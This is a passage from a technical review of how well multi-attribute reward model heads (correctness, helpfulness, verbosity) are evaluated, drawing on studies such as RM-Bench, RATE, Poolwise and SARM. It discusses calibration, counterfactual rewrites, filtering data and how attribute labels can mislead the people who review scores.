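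*RM-Bench* (2024) used pairs like these to audit the correctness and verbosity heads of Nemotron-4-340B. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong response, both in concise and detailed versions. If the heads worked well, correctness scores would separate right responses from wrong ones, and verbosity scores would separate detailed responses from concise ones. The correctness scores did this clearly only on safety prompts. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

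The audit's scatter plot of this result pools all the prompts, which can exaggerate the failure. If the right and wrong answers score 3.0 and 2.5 on one problem and 2.2 and 1.8 on another, the groups overlap even though the head orders both pairs correctly. But Nemotron's accuracy at choosing the right response was also low, at 59.8% in maths and 59.4% in code, compared with 87.5% in safety. Even in safety, the correctness head may mainly detect harmful content.

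A head's score can also change when a response is edited on the attribute the head is meant to measure, even if the head measures nothing distinct from the other heads. This may have been true of SMORM's correctness head, whose score gap between correct and incorrect responses matched the helpfulness head's.

#### Correcting for unwanted changes in rewrites

Developers will usually have a language model make the edits, and it may change more than they asked, which can mislead them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening so that each review began with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if the reward model gives reviews lower scores for starting with a vowel.

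They solve this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. The restored review began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

The correction works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the target attribute's effect. Those assumptions are reasonable for typos but doubtful for correctness. A model asked to fix an error may add an explanation, while one asked to introduce an error may just change a number, so the two versions differ in length as well as accuracy. Reber and colleagues tested total rewards rather than separate heads, but a developer could apply the same method to each column of the table above.

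### Calibration and score ranges

Wang and colleagues call their regression scores well calibrated because they usually stay within the rating scale, but a head that gives every response a 3 would also pass this test. A stricter test checks predictions against ratings held out of training. Responses with a predicted correctness of about 3 should have an average rating of about 3. The developer should also check subgroups. If short responses in that group average 3.4 and long ones 2.6, the overall average may be 3 even though the head overrates long responses.

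Other papers use "calibrated" to describe confidence in a choice. *WildReward* (2026) checks whether a reward model is right about pairs more often when it is more confident, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does something similar for choices among four responses. Adding 100 to every score would not change either result, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether scores can select good responses across different prompts. It pooled 1,512 responses from the original HelpSteer dataset and, for each of six reward models, kept the 30% that the model scored highest. Three of the models, including ArmoRM, had attribute heads, and the test used only their helpfulness scores. The other three had learned from comparisons.

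| How the 30% were chosen | Average human rating, 0–4 |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.83 |
| Three comparison-trained models | 3.20–3.27 |
| Three helpfulness heads | 3.28–3.33 |
| By the human ratings themselves | 3.73 |

The helpfulness heads did slightly better, possibly because two of the three models had trained on HelpSteer ratings. The comparison-trained models did surprisingly well, given that their loss doesn't constrain the overall level of each prompt's scores. Apparently a shared network still learns a useful level. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, all six models chose worse responses.

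Their training experiment is better evidence that absolute labels help. They trained three versions of Qwen3-1.7B on HelpSteer ratings. One learned each prompt's true average rating, one learned averages shuffled between prompts, and one learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The version with the true averages selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than the shuffled version's and 0.12 points higher than the differences-only version's. However, the differences-only version was the most accurate at ordering responses to the same prompt, at 76.1% compared with 75.3% for the version with true averages, so an ordinary preference benchmark would have ranked it above the version that selected better responses.

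The scores' absolute level was less reliable on new data. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half, but 46–60% in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of the increase may reflect better responses, because stronger models wrote those in HelpSteer2. But the scores also varied too much from prompt to prompt. In HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variance in human ratings but 34–64% of the variance in the models' scores. A developer should therefore reset any threshold, including one on an attribute head, when the prompts or responses change.

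### Finding faults, filtering data and steering

Even fairly inaccurate attribute scores can help find faults. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain a serious error, but 20% of those with the lowest correctness scores do. Someone who reads the low-scoring answers will find errors ten times as fast as someone who reads answers at random, and will lose only a few minutes to each false alarm. This works only if the low-scoring answers contain more errors, which is easy to check by also reading a random sample.

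Examining attributes separately can also reveal bad training labels. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) estimated how strongly each training example influenced its own loss, and treated high influence as a sign of an unreliable label. Many examples had low influence when all the dimensions were combined but high influence on one, such as factual consistency, so filtering by a combined score would have kept them.

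The case for using attribute heads to filter responses is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. The comparison-trained models above selected nearly as well from the pooled responses, even though Wang and colleagues argue that only regression scores allow an absolute threshold. Better selection also may not produce a better policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between policies trained on data chosen with the original scores and policies trained on data chosen with the less effective adjusted scores.

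Steering a policy with attribute scores is easy, but checking the result requires an independent measure. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on preferences computed from ArmoRM's attribute scores, then evaluated it on five ArmoRM scores. Three of the five were not used in training, which makes the test harder, but all 19 of ArmoRM's attribute heads share the same backbone and may share its mistakes. A higher honesty score therefore shows that the policy has learned what the honesty head rewards, which may differ from honesty itself.

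Developers can also adjust a reward without attribute heads. *BiasReducer* (2026) finds the direction in a reward model's features that varies with an attribute, then edits the reward head to depend less on it while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that an attribute score doesn't show which features produced it. Their alternative, SARM, needs only comparisons. The 8B version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response, and the reward is exactly the weighted sum of the active features. A developer can change the weight of a single feature, such as one related to safety.

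SARM features can also have names that don't match what they measure, because GPT-4o names each feature after reading examples of text that activate it. An attribute head is named first, and may not learn to measure the attribute it is named for. The tests with edited responses apply to both.

#### Labels that reassure without informing

An inaccurate score can do more harm when it has a reassuring name. A reviewer who sees "correctness: 3.8" may check the facts less carefully than one who sees a plain reward of 3.8. The risk is greatest in maths and code, where Nemotron's correctness head did poorly and readers may most want help. A single reward has the same hidden errors and gives the reviewer even less to question, but its name doesn't imply that anyone has checked the facts.

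The published evidence can't settle this disagreement. For Nemotron, RM-Bench examined two heads. For ArmoRM, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked one helpfulness head against human ratings, but these studies didn't test the other 18. None of the studies tested whether people find more errors when they can see attribute scores. An experiment could give three groups of reviewers the same answers, some with planted mistakes, and show one group the attribute scores, another a single reward and the third no score. If the group with attribute scores overlooked more of the mistakes that the correctness head had missed than the other groups did, the correctness label would be doing harm.

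Until someone runs that experiment, developers can publish a test result beside each attribute's name. For a correctness head used on code, the result could be how often the head scores a working program above a broken one of similar length.
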